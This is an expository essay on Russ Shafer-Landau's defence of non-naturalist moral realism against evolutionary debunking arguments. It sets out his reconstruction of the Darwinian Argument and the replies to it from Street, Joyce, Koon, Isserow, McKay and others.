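# Russ Shafer-Landau's Defence of Moral Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking

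## How is evolution supposed to undermine moral knowledge?

Russ Shafer-Landau's *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (2012) defends moral realism against an argument from evolution. Shafer-Landau, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, had already defended realism in a 2003 book. His critics here, chiefly the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, think that the evolutionary history of human moral beliefs leaves realists unable to explain how anyone could know right from wrong. This is a debunking argument, which claims that the way a belief came about undermines it.

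Shafer-Landau defines moral realism as the combination of three claims: sincere moral judgments express beliefs, not just feelings or wishes; some of these beliefs are true; and their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, including those people would have under ideal conditions, such as after long reflection with all the facts. A realist who thinks torture is wrong therefore thinks it would stay wrong even if every well-informed person came to approve of it.

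Naturalist realists think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, much as water is H2O, while non-naturalists such as Shafer-Landau deny this. Street's own view is constructivism, on which moral truths follow from agents' attitudes. On the version she uses as her example, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their value judgments would survive if they tested them all against one another and made them consistent. People can still be wrong about a particular case, since they may not have done this testing, but no moral truth is independent of the whole set of their attitudes.

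In the theory of knowledge, warrant is what a true belief needs to be knowledge, and a defeater is a consideration that removes a belief's warrant. Both sides of the dispute accept that many ordinary moral beliefs have presumptive warrant, which stands unless something defeats it, but debunkers think that evolution supplies a defeater.

### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) supplies the empirical half of the case. People across times and cultures tend to think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay a kindness. Street contrasts these judgments with reversed ones, such as that a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it. Creatures who lived by the reversed judgments would have left few descendants. We find the first kind of judgment everywhere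 and the second almost nowhere, which Street takes as good evidence that natural selection has had a very large influence on what human beings value.

Street thinks selection worked directly on crude tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel toward feeding its young, rather than on moral principles. Those tendencies later shaped the judgments that people put into words. Had we evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would presumably be very different. Street grants that culture, history and rational reflection also shaped our moral judgments. She calls her biology speculative, and her philosophical conclusion is conditional on its being roughly right.

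The realist then has to explain how, if at all, this evolutionary history is related to moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks.

If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the moral truth, then relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat may reach Bermuda, but only by luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. Given how many moral outlooks are possible, Street thinks such luck extremely unlikely and concludes that most of our value judgments would probably be mistaken.

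A realist may object that people reflect on their values, and that reflection might correct evolution's influence. Street's reply, the most important move on this side of the dilemma, is that we always judge some values by relying on others. If all the values we started with are contaminated, so are the ones we use to correct them, and centuries of careful moral thought would have compared mistaken judgments with other mistaken judgments.

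The other option is to claim that selection tracked moral truth because grasping what they had reason to do helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, as noticing predators did. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, value judgments spread because they prompted useful responses to circumstances, somewhat as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, so more of their children survived, whether or not the judgment was true.

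Street thinks the rival explanation is clearly better. It needs no extra set of facts, and it makes clear how the advantage arose, whereas it is obscure why grasping a non-natural moral truth would help anyone to survive. As she puts it, a creature cannot run into such truths or be eaten by them. The rival explanation also covers more, including the widespread tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders. Many realists regard that tendency as a moral mistake, so they can hardly explain it as a perception of moral truth. Unlike a false belief about a nearby tiger, a false moral belief could be just as adaptive as a true one. Justin Horn argues in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* that even if our fundamental duty were to kill our offspring, believing that we ought to look after them would be exactly as adaptive as it is now.

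Street holds that a realist who gives up the tracking hypothesis, on which selection favoured moral insight as such, must accept that our moral beliefs could match the moral truth only by chance. Shafer-Landau does not defend the tracking hypothesis, but he disputes that these are the only two options.

The constructivist can accept the same biology without difficulty. She holds that moral truth depends on the attitudes we end up with after testing our attitudes against one another. Since natural selection helped to give us those attitudes, she would expect some overlap between what is adaptive and what is good.

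### Joyce's pill

Joyce raises a similar worry through a thought experiment in *The Evolution of Morality*, which Neil Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that produces this belief. The discovery should shake your faith in the belief, because you would have held it whether or not there was any evidence for it, but it does not show that the belief is false. Joyce thinks that the evolutionary account of morality is a discovery of the same sort. Scientists can explain why we make moral judgments without assuming that the judgments are true, and once we see this, he argues, we have no grounds for holding or rejecting them.

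As Sinclair points out, Joyce's evolutionary hypothesis is about why humans can think in moral terms at all, while Street's is about why they lean toward particular moral judgments. A pill that implants a single belief is a poor match for a general capacity, so Joyce adds a second pill that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, with stray triggers in the environment determining which ones. He thinks these beliefs would be no better justified.

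Shafer-Landau discusses a weaker version of the story, in which you learn only that such pills exist and erase the memory of taking one, so you cannot rule out that you have. He reads Joyce this way because Joyce makes only modest claims about how much evolution has influenced our moral thinking. A comparison in Katia Vavova's *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (2014) shows why the difference matters. If an optometrist's tests suggest that you are blue-green colour-blind, you have a real reason to doubt that the wall in front of you is green. A sceptic who remarks that all your senses might be deceiving you has done no tests, and most people dismiss the remark. Finding out that you took the pill is like getting the optometrist's results, while merely being unable to rule it out is closer to hearing the sceptic's remark. A debunker who wants to cast doubt on morality in particular needs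 the optometrist's kind of evidence.

### Doubting a belief without knowing the truth

Shafer-Landau distinguishes two ways of criticising a belief by its origins, one that relies on knowledge of the subject and one that does not. We often use the first. For example, we distrust colour judgments made through tinted glasses because we know what colours things are and how the glasses distort them. Debunkers cannot argue this way about morality, so they have to show that moral beliefs have a bad source without first knowing which ones are true. If they could pick out the moral beliefs that evolution got wrong, the rest of us could use the same knowledge to correct for evolution's influence, and the threat to moral knowledge would disappear.

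So debunkers need what Shafer-Landau calls an agnostic critique, which takes no view about where the truth lies. His example is a man who announces that the oceans hold exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish. You have no idea how many fish there are, but you learn that he took the number from the U.S. trade deficit for 2011, assuming the two must be equal. That is enough to dismiss his belief. The economists may have measured the deficit accurately, and the man may even be right about the fish, but only by luck, since nothing connects the two figures.

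Debunkers argue that the evolutionary forces that shaped our moral beliefs had essentially nothing to do with moral truth, as realists conceive of it. This charge is cleverer and harder to answer than the charge that evolution led us into error, because a realist who replies by listing some true moral beliefs that evolution gave us seems to assume what is in question.

### The Darwinian Argument

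None of the debunkers sets out the reasoning premise by premise, so Shafer-Landau does it for them, passing over most of their differences to get at what he considers the most serious challenge they share. He calls the result the Darwinian Argument. "Moral faculties" in it means whatever mental mechanisms and processes produce our moral beliefs. In paraphrase, its core runs:

- **D1.** If moral realism is true, and evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties so that they favour some moral beliefs over others, then it would be a massive coincidence if those faculties were reliable.
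- **D2.** If their reliability would be a massive coincidence, then, unless something independent confirms it, we have decisive reason to think them unreliable.
- **D3.** Nothing independent confirms it. We can check our moral faculties only by relying on moral beliefs that they produced.
- **D4.** So if realism is true and evolution has shaped our moral faculties in this way, we have decisive reason to think them unreliable.
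- **D5.** Evolution has shaped them in this way.
- **D6.** So if realism is true, we have decisive reason to think our moral faculties unreliable.

According to D1, realism and evolution together lead to a coincidence. According to D2, this coincidence leads to distrust if there is no outside check, and D3 rules out such a check. D4 follows from these three premises and is conditional on both realism and evolution. D5 is the claim that the evolutionary condition is true, so D6 is conditional only on realism.

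D2 needs its proviso because a woman whose beliefs on some topic are known to come from brainwashing may still be entitled to them if she also has evidence that the brainwashing did not influence. According to D3, there is no such evidence for moral beliefs, because facts from outside morality cannot by themselves establish which moral beliefs are true.

The remaining steps go from distrust of our moral faculties to a lack of moral knowledge. If we have a decisive, accessible reason to think these faculties unreliable, it defeats whatever warrant our moral beliefs had (D7). The reason is accessible, since anyone can follow the argument (D8). So if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unwarranted (D9). Knowledge requires warrant (D10), so if realism is true, we have no moral knowledge (D11).

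The argument depends heavily on the wording in D1 and D5 about favouring some beliefs over others. Human beings can do chemistry only because their brains evolved, but nobody distrusts chemists on that account, since selection never pushed anyone toward one chemical theory over another. An evolved capacity casts doubt on the beliefs it produces only when selection has favoured particular beliefs. Horn builds the same requirement into his own version of the challenge. This requirement also explains why Shafer-Landau does not rest the argument on Joyce's hypothesis that we owe our moral concepts to evolution. He replies that we may well owe our mathematical and perceptual concepts to evolution too, and that this casts no doubt on arithmetic.

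The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has objected that debunkers do not need D5. He thinks they need only the claim that our moral beliefs would have been the same even if the basic moral truths had been very different. Shafer-Landau answers that the best reason to believe this claim would be strong evidence that selection worked as D5 describes. He seems right to keep the premise, because without it the argument would have little to do with evolution.

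D11 is a conditional, and it leaves open whether realism is true. There could be moral facts of the kind realists describe that nobody is in a position to know. To reject realism on the basis of D11, one must add that we have some moral knowledge, or at least that wholesale moral scepticism is too implausible to accept. Horn and Street take this further step. Joyce instead doubts moral judgments themselves. Shafer-Landau agrees that realism would have almost no appeal if it led to total scepticism, so he cannot simply accept D11.

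Shafer-Landau leaves a good part of the argument unchallenged. He finds D2 plausible and does not contest any step from D7 to D11. He remarks of D8 that it would be discomfiting if realists could keep their moral knowledge only by refusing to hear about the debunkers. He accepts D3 for most of the paper, but raises a tentative doubt about it near the end. Perhaps the mental capacity behind some moral beliefs is the same one that gives us a priori knowledge, which does not rest on observation. If so, our confidence in that capacity in other areas would extend to morality. He leaves open whether this can work.

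The remaining premises are D5 and D1. Against D5, Shafer-Landau argues that the evolutionary story is still largely speculation, and that some well-supported moral beliefs, such as those that favour kindness to distant strangers, do not seem adaptive. A later paper, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, collects empirical and theoretical doubts about Street and Joyce's particular hypotheses. Shafer-Landau thinks debunkers must establish every premise before they can defeat the warrant that moral beliefs start with, so an unproven D5 is already a serious problem for them. Yet he admits that a realist who relied on this alone would be "hostage to the fortunes of future empirical research". He therefore spends the largest part of the paper on D1, where he distinguishes five possible meanings of "massive coincidence" and argues that none of them adequately supports the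 premise.

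## Would it be a coincidence if evolved moral beliefs were true?

### Low odds

The simplest argument for a coincidence is that people could hold indefinitely many sets of moral beliefs, and evolution has led us to only a few. Debunkers ask us to set aside all our moral views while we assess them. If we do, we have no reason to think our own set is more likely to be true than any other, so the chance that it is true seems tiny. Shafer-Landau raises three objections to this estimate.

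Shafer-Landau doubts that every moral view that can be stated is a real candidate for the truth. Street allows that, for all a realist can say in advance, our children's lives might be worthless. But Shafer-Landau suggests that someone who understands and rejects the claim that genocide, rape and sadism have features that make them wrong is no longer talking about morality, and uses "wrong" for some other concept. If accepting certain moral claims is part of knowing what moral words mean, a realist can rely on those claims without assuming that our moral faculties are reliable, and fewer moral views remain as candidates. In 2012 he only expressed sympathy for this idea. He and Terence Cuneo developed it in a 2014 article, where they call such claims moral fixed points.

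Many philosophers have resisted this proposal. Error theorists, who think there are no moral facts and so all claims about right and wrong are false, reject the fixed points, yet they seem to understand them as well as anyone does. Daan Evers and Bart Streumer deny that the fixed points are conceptual truths in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, and Stephen Ingram and Christos Kyriacou have debated whether error theorists must have a poor grasp of moral concepts. Werner (2020), in *Why conceptual competence won't help the non-naturalist epistemologist*, doubts that competence with concepts can give non-naturalists the link they need between moral beliefs and moral truth. We can imagine creatures who evolved a concept much like wrongness but with other fixed points, so that for them disloyalty to the group is plainly the worst of crimes and cruelty to outsiders hardly matters.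 They would be as competent with their concept as we are with ours. A debunker can then ask why evolution should have given us, and not them, the concept that picks out what people really have reason to avoid.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, with John Bengson, defend the wider view in *The Moral Universe* (2024). They trace basic moral truths to the essences of moral properties, for example to what it is for an act to be wrong. This would explain why such truths could not have been otherwise, but it is less clear that it would explain how natural selection gave us the right concepts.

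Shafer-Landau's second objection is stronger. As with moral beliefs, we could have had indefinitely many sets of perceptual beliefs, and our senses lead us to only a few. If we had to set aside all our perceptual beliefs before judging the senses, the same argument would show that nobody knows there is a table in the room, which hardly any debunker accepts. So the fact that evolution narrowed our possible moral beliefs is not, by itself, evidence that it led us to false ones.

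Shafer-Landau also argues that constructivists face the same problem, since our moral beliefs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones on any theory. Street would answer that her theory supplies a procedure for getting from people's attitudes to moral truths, so a constructivist can work out what is right without first assuming any moral claims. Shafer-Landau replies that realists may find a standard for what moral words refer to, and that constructivists disagree just as much about which procedure is correct. He adds that Street never asks whether evolution might have produced her own preference for constructivism. This objection is the least satisfying of the three because it relies on a standard that realists have yet to supply. He admits that it also doesn't work against error theorists.

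The comparison with perception defeats simple counting, but Koon (2024) gives a better version of the argument in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*. He considers only the moral outlooks that evolution could easily have given us. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, yet chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated while bonobos are fairly peaceful. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes this difference to the fact that chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos, on the other side of the Congo River, did not. Koon argues that if such a small difference in conditions can have such a large effect, slightly different conditions could have given humans very different moral instincts.

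He compares this to a roulette wheel where each pocket is a set of beliefs about some subject. If the sets largely contradict one another, most of them must contain many false beliefs, so anyone who takes their beliefs from the wheel will probably be wrong about a good deal. You can see this without knowing anything about the subject. The comparison with perception is weaker here, since selection would favour fairly accurate eyesight in almost any environment.

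Koon's logic is stronger than his evidence. The apes show that behaviour can change quickly, but this does not by itself show the same about the considered moral beliefs of creatures who argue with one another and write things down. He also exempts a few instincts that selection would favour almost anywhere, such as seeing one's own pain as bad and feeling affection for one's children, and these are among the beliefs that realists would most like to keep.

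### Beliefs we would hold even if they were false

Debunkers often suggest that we would hold our moral beliefs even if they were false, because selection pushed us toward useful beliefs. Our moral beliefs would then be like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which may be right today but would show 20 whatever the temperature.

Realists have a quick answer, because they usually think the basic moral truths are necessary, like those of arithmetic. If so, these truths could not have been false, and there is nothing to say about what we would believe if they were. Shafer-Landau does not think this answer is good enough. Most of our moral beliefs concern particular people and events and are not necessary truths. People can also believe a necessary truth for a bad reason, as when someone guesses the answer to a sum.

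Clarke-Doane, who is not a debunker himself, shows how to restate the worry. We need only be able to intelligibly imagine that the moral truths were very different, even if this is not strictly possible. If our moral beliefs would still have been the same, they do not seem to respond to the truth.

Shafer-Landau mentions two possible replies. One is that we cannot intelligibly imagine a morality that requires wanton killing and celebrates misery, which returns to the dispute about fixed points. The other is that we should judge a way of forming beliefs by how it performs in normal circumstances. Our eyes would mislead us in a world run by a deceiving demon, but that hardly counts against relying on them in this one. He endorses neither reply, because he thinks a worry would remain even if both worked. Someone who forecasts the weather from the astrology column might have an excellent record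 and still be right only by accident, because nothing in the column is a reason to expect rain. Moral beliefs that evolution simply installed in us would, if true, be true by accident in the same way.

Shafer-Landau takes this to be the real point of Joyce's pill. On his reading, Joyce needs the principle that we must suspend a belief whenever we cannot rule out that something like the pill caused it. But for almost any belief, we cannot rule out that a demon or a manipulative neuroscientist caused it, so the principle would leave us with almost no knowledge. This reply seems decisive against the argument as Shafer-Landau states it.

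A bolder debunker might claim that our moral beliefs probably do have such a cause. Shafer-Landau answers that nobody has shown this. The pill determines what you believe about Napoleon, but as far as anyone knows, selection only inclines us toward some moral beliefs, and debunkers have not shown that it influenced all of the plausible ones, even indirectly. He also cites Kevin Brosnan's point that nobody can calculate how likely our moral beliefs are to be true without first assuming how likely certain moral claims are to be true, and debunkers have ruled out making such assumptions.

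Justin Morton reformulated the argument in 2016 so that debunkers would not have to go through our moral beliefs one by one. His version requires only that selection gave us the belief that there are categorical reasons, which apply to people whatever they want. If realism is true, every claim that something is right or wrong implies that such reasons exist, so if we lose our warrant for believing in them, we lose it for our other moral beliefs too. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, argues in much the same way from the beliefs that other people's lives and interests matter and that we sometimes ought to do things we neither want to do nor gain from.

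This strengthens the debunker's argument. It no longer helps a realist to point out that kindness to distant strangers seems useless for survival, because anyone who thinks such kindness is right already accepts both of Koon's beliefs. A realist can still ask which beliefs support which. Most of us are far surer that it is wrong to torture a child than of any general claim about categorical reasons, and we might reasonably accept the general claim because of the particular one. Koon replies that being sure counts for little once we have evidence that the faculty behind our certainty is unreliable.

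### Useful beliefs and true ones

Debunkers may argue that the only confirmed effect of selection on our beliefs is to make them adaptive. Perhaps selection also steered us toward moral truth, but we could confirm that only by assuming some moral truths. Without that confirmation, it would be a coincidence if our moral faculties were reliable.

Shafer-Landau replies that the same worry applies to sight and hearing. The natural response is that false perceptual beliefs are dangerous, so adaptive ones will mostly be true. But we know they are dangerous because we have identified some and seen what happened to the people who held them, which requires trusting other perceptions. He argues that if we may trust some perceptions while assessing perception, we may also trust some moral beliefs while assessing morality.

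He adds that we cannot tell whether false moral beliefs are any less adaptive unless we know which ones are false. This seems too quick. In Horn's example, we can see that the belief that one should care for one's offspring would be equally adaptive whether or not it is true, even if we don't know whether it is.

Koon explains why the two cases might differ. His argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well we judge a subject rather than about the subject itself. In one example, a colleague tells Alex that she has spiked his coffee with a drug that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He cannot reassure himself by reasoning that the geese are plainly there, so he must not be hallucinating. According to Koon, once we have evidence that a faculty is unreliable, we cannot use the beliefs it produces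 to decide whether to trust it.

Koon's rule applies only when the independent evidence, taken as a whole, suggests that a faculty is unreliable. It does not require us to prove a faculty reliable before we use it. That requirement would rule out perceptual knowledge, since we can check the senses only by using them. We have no independent evidence that the senses are unreliable, and the biology we have learned with their help indicates that selection favoured accurate vision. According to the best accounts of moral instincts, by contrast, selection favoured them because they helped our ancestors to cooperate.

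Koon thinks the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs is evidence that they are unreliable, because things made or selected for one job are usually no good at another. A heart, for example, pumps blood well but cannot do arithmetic. Vavova had objected that debunkers cannot show our moral beliefs to be unreliable without assuming something about what morality is like. Koon offers a counterexample in which a physicist gives Pete a clicking black box and tells him that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then finds out that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he still has no idea what such fields are or whether they exist.

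Koon accepts that there are exceptions. Willow bark contains a compound related to aspirin, although trees did not evolve bark to cure headaches. A realist will say that moral instincts are like willow bark, because morality is largely about living well with others and an instinct for cooperation is just what one would need to understand it. Koon objects that we believe this about morality only because of our moral instincts, which would make the realist's reasoning no better than Alex's.

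The fixed points matter more here than they did to the counting argument. If it is part of the concept of morality that it concerns other people's welfare, a realist could say so without relying on a suspect instinct. Koon allows both debunkers and realists to use ordinary moral concepts. Unlike Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, he denies that these concepts bring any substantive moral claims with them, since philosophers with very different theories of ethics share the same concepts.

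Koon says that the ban on using a suspect faculty's own results is the least secure part of his argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, for instance, thinks we should weigh all our evidence together, including the suspect faculty's results. On that view, we might be justified in keeping a very strong moral conviction even after learning about its evolutionary origins. Koon has more confidence in an example about aliens who feel bound to stay out of certain "forbidden zones" on their planet and have built an elaborate ethics around the prohibition. Visiting scientists work out that these zones were once radioactive, and that natural selection favoured an aversion to them because the radiation damaged the aliens' reproductive cells. It seems that the aliens should give up their belief, and a realist needs to explain why we are better placed than they are, which Shafer-Landau's comparison with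 perception does not do.

### What science leaves out

Street's case can also suggest a more sweeping argument: the best-confirmed scientific account of where our moral faculties came from does not imply that they are reliable, so it would be a coincidence if they were. Shafer-Landau thinks the premise about science is probably true, but he rejects the inference because the best available account of something may still be a poor one. No empirical account implies that our capacity for philosophy is reliable either, so the same inference would discredit all philosophical arguments, including this one and Street's own case for preferring constructivism to realism, which does not rest on experimental confirmation.

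Shafer-Landau's reply works against this argument. But a debunker who follows Koon can drop the inference, because Koon relies on positive evidence that selection shaped moral instincts for something other than truth. He does not think a lack of scientific support for those instincts is enough.

A related objection does apply to Koon. Any debunking argument needs a principle about when we should give up a belief, and such principles are normative too. If evolution undermines our beliefs about what we ought to do, perhaps it also undermines our beliefs about what we ought to believe. The argument would then undermine the principle it relies on.

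Koon first answers that scientists know too little about how our standards of evidence evolved for anyone to run the parallel argument yet, though he admits that this may change. He then describes Eric, who reaches conclusions on some hard moral questions and afterwards learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all normative reasoning, including reasoning about evidence. By the logic of the objection, Eric may keep his moral conclusions because he cannot trust the principle that gives him reason to doubt them. This is absurd, since another reason to distrust himself can hardly make those conclusions respectable again. He should suspend judgment about all of it.

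The example shows that a realist cannot rescue moral knowledge by pointing out that the debunker's principle is in doubt too. But Eric's position doesn't suit a debunker, who wants us to accept a conclusion and not just give up. Koon suggests that the evidence about evolution may undermine our moral beliefs even if we can no longer endorse the argument that explains why. He also points out that most debunkers are not realists about standards of evidence, and so see no mystery in how we come to know them. He concedes that moral realism and realism about these standards are probably either both true or both false. So anyone who thinks that we should proportion our beliefs to the evidence, and that this is a fact independent of all attitudes, has some reason to resist his conclusion.

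### Moral facts that cause nothing

The last version of the argument is that if evolution, upbringing, culture and other natural causes fully explain our moral beliefs, then moral facts played no part in producing them, and it would be a coincidence if those beliefs were true. Evolution is only one of these causes, and any complete natural explanation would support the argument equally well. The argument is therefore closer to an old worry about non-naturalism than to a debunking argument as Vavova understands it, which she says must be empirical and targeted.

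Naturalists can easily answer that if moral facts are natural facts, they may be among the natural causes of our moral beliefs. Shafer-Landau cannot give this answer, so he explores two others.

One reply is that non-natural moral facts do cause moral beliefs. Economic and biological facts depend on lower-level physical ones, yet we still say that a recession caused a bankruptcy. Perhaps an act's wrongness can likewise cause people to see that the act is wrong, even though its wrongness depends on its natural features. Critics may find it suspicious that moral facts would directly cause nothing except beliefs about themselves, but Shafer-Landau thinks the same is true of the fact that 113 + 223 = 336. He does not claim to have shown that moral facts have effects, which almost all non-naturalists deny. The analogy with recessions is also shaky, because naturalists can readily see a recession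 as made up of what people buy, sell and owe, while a non-natural fact is supposed to be something more than the natural facts it depends on.

In his preferred answer, Shafer-Landau grants that moral facts cause nothing. Facts about numbers and about what is possible or necessary presumably cause nothing either, yet we know many of them, and it is no accident that people who understand a proof tend to believe its conclusion. Matt Bedke argues that non-naturalists face a cosmic coincidence if physical events have only physical causes and moral facts have no effects. Shafer-Landau replies that this reasoning would make all a priori knowledge a miracle. On realist assumptions, basic moral principles are necessary truths, and he sees no reason why a capacity that works for other necessary truths should fail for moral ones. Unless debunkers supply a reason, a priori moral knowledge remains a serious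 possibility.

This shows that a fact isn't unknowable just because it causes nothing. But it might help non-naturalists less than they hope, because how we know about numbers is itself a long-standing puzzle, known as the Benacerraf problem. Werner, in *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought*, notes that critics have extended that problem to morality and that philosophers still disagree about whether non-naturalists can solve it. Arithmetic also has a record of agreement and successful use that morality lacks.

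Koon would say that evolution supplies the missing reason for doubt, since selection shaped our moral instincts for cooperation rather than insight. But he makes a concession that is important to Shafer-Landau. He is not sure that any evolutionary argument against realism would work if selection had never shaped our moral beliefs and they came instead from a completely general capacity for processing information.

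## What can a realist use to check moral beliefs that evolution may have shaped?

### Beliefs that evolution did not shape

If selection left some of our moral beliefs alone, realists could use those beliefs to judge the rest. Shafer-Landau calls this strategy the Natural Reply. In paraphrase, it runs:

- **N1.** If evolution did not produce some of our moral beliefs with strong presumptive warrant, and we can know which ones these are, then we can use them to assess the beliefs that evolution did produce.
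- **N2.** Evolution did not produce some of these well-warranted beliefs.
- **N3.** We can know which ones these are.
- **N4.** So we can use them to assess the beliefs that evolution did produce.

N2 also casts doubt on D5, the premise that evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties.

The philosopher Michael Huemer had already answered debunkers in this way, using purely formal beliefs. One is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Another is that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. Shafer-Landau objects that such beliefs have too little content to support any particular moral view, even if evolution did not shape them. For example, someone who ranks cruelty above kindness and kindness above indifference can satisfy Huemer's first principle just by ranking cruelty above indifference too.

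So he looks for beliefs with more content. Debunkers' main evidence that evolution shaped a moral belief is that the belief is adaptive, so a belief that is not adaptive probably came from somewhere else. His candidates include compassion for vulnerable strangers, kindness to small animals, concern for distant peoples and future generations, and speaking truth to power.

This test is easy to misapply. Peter Singer thinks evolution makes many moral intuitions suspect, but mostly not consequentialist ones. He says the intuition that it is bad when a person is killed does not seem to come from our evolutionary past. But Shafer-Landau points out that a strong aversion to death is surely adaptive.

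Debunkers can answer that evolution produced the seemingly maladaptive beliefs indirectly. Perhaps selection favoured sympathy and a readiness to return favours, and these dispositions later led people to care about strangers and animals. Shafer-Landau allows that this may be plausible, but he thinks debunkers need a well-supported explanation for every such belief and are very far from having one. If they insist that an explanation must exist anyway, their view may become untestable, because they count a belief's usefulness as evidence that evolution influenced it but do not count uselessness as evidence against this.

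Shafer-Landau's demand for a separate explanation of every belief seems excessive. Good evidence that sympathy evolved, and that concern for strangers grows out of it, would explain most of the beliefs he lists. But he is right that debunkers need that evidence.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues that escaping selection may not make a belief more trustworthy. We can trust simple arithmetic partly because creatures who got it wrong left fewer descendants. If a moral intuition came instead from an accident such as random genetic drift, it would be an even worse guide to moral truth.

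Culture is a more promising source, but McKay argues that moral ideas also spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. People who think contraception is wrong tend to have more children and can pass the belief on to them. People who think they have a duty to impose their way of life on others may absorb or destroy those who disagree. Even the belief that everyone should have equal access to education may have spread because it brings economic advantages. McKay, a theist, thinks the best reply is that God made our moral intuitions reliable, but Shafer-Landau's defence does not appeal to God.

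A realist can reply that a belief still has its presumptive warrant when we don't know where it came from. McKay agrees that we can trust a faculty without first explaining why it is reliable. But he thinks realists are not justified in rejecting natural or cultural selection as the explanation for moral beliefs if they have no other account of where those beliefs came from.

### If nobody knows how morality evolved

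Debunkers can also argue from the lack of evidence. If we cannot tell which moral beliefs evolution produced, N3 is false. Shafer-Landau develops this into what he calls the Uncertainty Argument. For all we know, there is a reasonable chance that evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties. If moral realism is true, then for all we know there is also a reasonable chance that these faculties are unreliable. In that case, we must suspend judgment about all our moral beliefs.

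Shafer-Landau grants the first step of the Uncertainty Argument and does not contest the last. He objects to the second because he thinks people find it plausible only if they already accept D1, the premise that it would be a massive coincidence if evolved moral faculties were reliable. If his case against D1 succeeds, it also answers the Uncertainty Argument.

Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, explains in more detail how little we know about why moral thinking evolved. Joyce's hypothesis is that it evolved because people cooperate more dependably when they believe they have to. But Robert Frank has explained the same behaviour by emotions such as guilt, which require no moral concepts. These emotions discourage people from betraying their partners and show on their faces, so others learn whom to trust. Joyce also thinks morality requires language. Since language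 itself depends on a good deal of cooperation, our ancestors were probably already cooperating a good deal before they made any moral judgments.

Isserow also criticizes Street, who compares basic value judgments to reflexes. Moral judgments vary with culture far more than this comparison suggests, and Street says little about how our ancestors' crude tendencies developed into reflective judgment.

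Realists can appeal to the biologist Francisco Ayala's hypothesis that morality is a by-product of our abilities to foresee the consequences of actions, to judge some things more desirable than others, and to choose between courses of action. On this view, we might use general intelligence to discover moral truths much as we use it to discover other truths. Ayala also denies any meaningful link between human morality and the social abilities of other animals, but Isserow points out that other apes seem capable of empathy and perhaps have a sense of fairness. She concludes that we should suspend judgment about which kind of history our morality has.

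Isserow argues that suspending judgment about whether evolution made our moral faculties reliable is itself dangerous for realists. She imagines Leia, who takes part in an experiment in which some people receive a placebo and others a drug that gives them beliefs about colours that have nothing to do with the actual colours. Nobody tells Leia which she received, or how many people received each. She looks at a square and writes "yellow". Isserow thinks that Leia does not know the square is yellow, even if it is, because Leia has no idea whether she formed her belief in a reliable way. If we have no idea whether evolution made our moral faculties reliable, we may lack moral knowledge for the same reason.

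Leia's case is harder to dismiss than the weak version of Joyce's pill, in which you know only that such pills exist. Leia knows that people in her own experiment took the drug, so she has a reason for doubt that doesn't apply to every belief. But Isserow grants for the sake of argument that we would lack moral knowledge if the debunkers' history were correct, and Shafer-Landau denies this. He could reply that the drug cuts the link between colour beliefs and colours, while nobody has shown that selection cut the link between moral beliefs and moral truths. Isserow's argument still matters to him because it implies that realists are not safe just because the evidence for D5 is weak.

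### Correcting for evolution by thinking

Shafer-Landau thinks that even if evolution distorted many of our moral beliefs, we could still correct for this, provided that evolution only inclines us toward certain beliefs and does not fix them. Abolitionists in the American South before the Civil War overcame what their society taught about slavery, and campaigners for women's suffrage overcame ideologies of male dominance. People can overcome such influences, though philosophers disagree about how they do it. Debunkers have given no reason to think that we can correct for culture but not for evolution.

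William FitzPatrick makes a similar case. He thinks we believe that the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong because we grasp what makes it wrong, for instance that it is cruel and demeaning. Natural selection gave us the basic abilities we use to reach this conclusion, but it did not determine the conclusion. Similarly, he argues, someone who believes in God because the universe seems fine-tuned need not give up that belief on learning that our distant ancestors believed in gods for reasons unrelated to the truth. He also takes the wide variation in moral judgment as evidence that people have often used their evolved abilities in new ways.

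McKay takes up Street's point that we always judge some values by relying on others. We cannot ask whether an act is wrong without some idea of what makes acts wrong, and he thinks we get that idea from concepts and intuitions that evolved. FitzPatrick suggests that we encounter value through emotional experience, given the right training. But McKay does not see how we could know which training is right except by moral intuition. He imagines a scientist whose assistants hand him inaccurate data and assure him that careful reflection will still lead him to the right conclusions, a problem computer scientists call "garbage in, garbage out".

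FitzPatrick says this objection begs the question by assuming that our moral beliefs are mostly garbage. McKay answers that he assumes only that the starting points are probably misleading, and argues from there to the conclusions. That is a fair reply, but FitzPatrick also disputes the assumption about the starting points. He sees no reason to grant that nearly all our moral intuitions come from evolution, since many may come from "more recent encounters with value".

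Shafer-Landau concedes that reflection would not help if evolution had distorted all its starting points, but he thinks debunkers have not shown that this happened.

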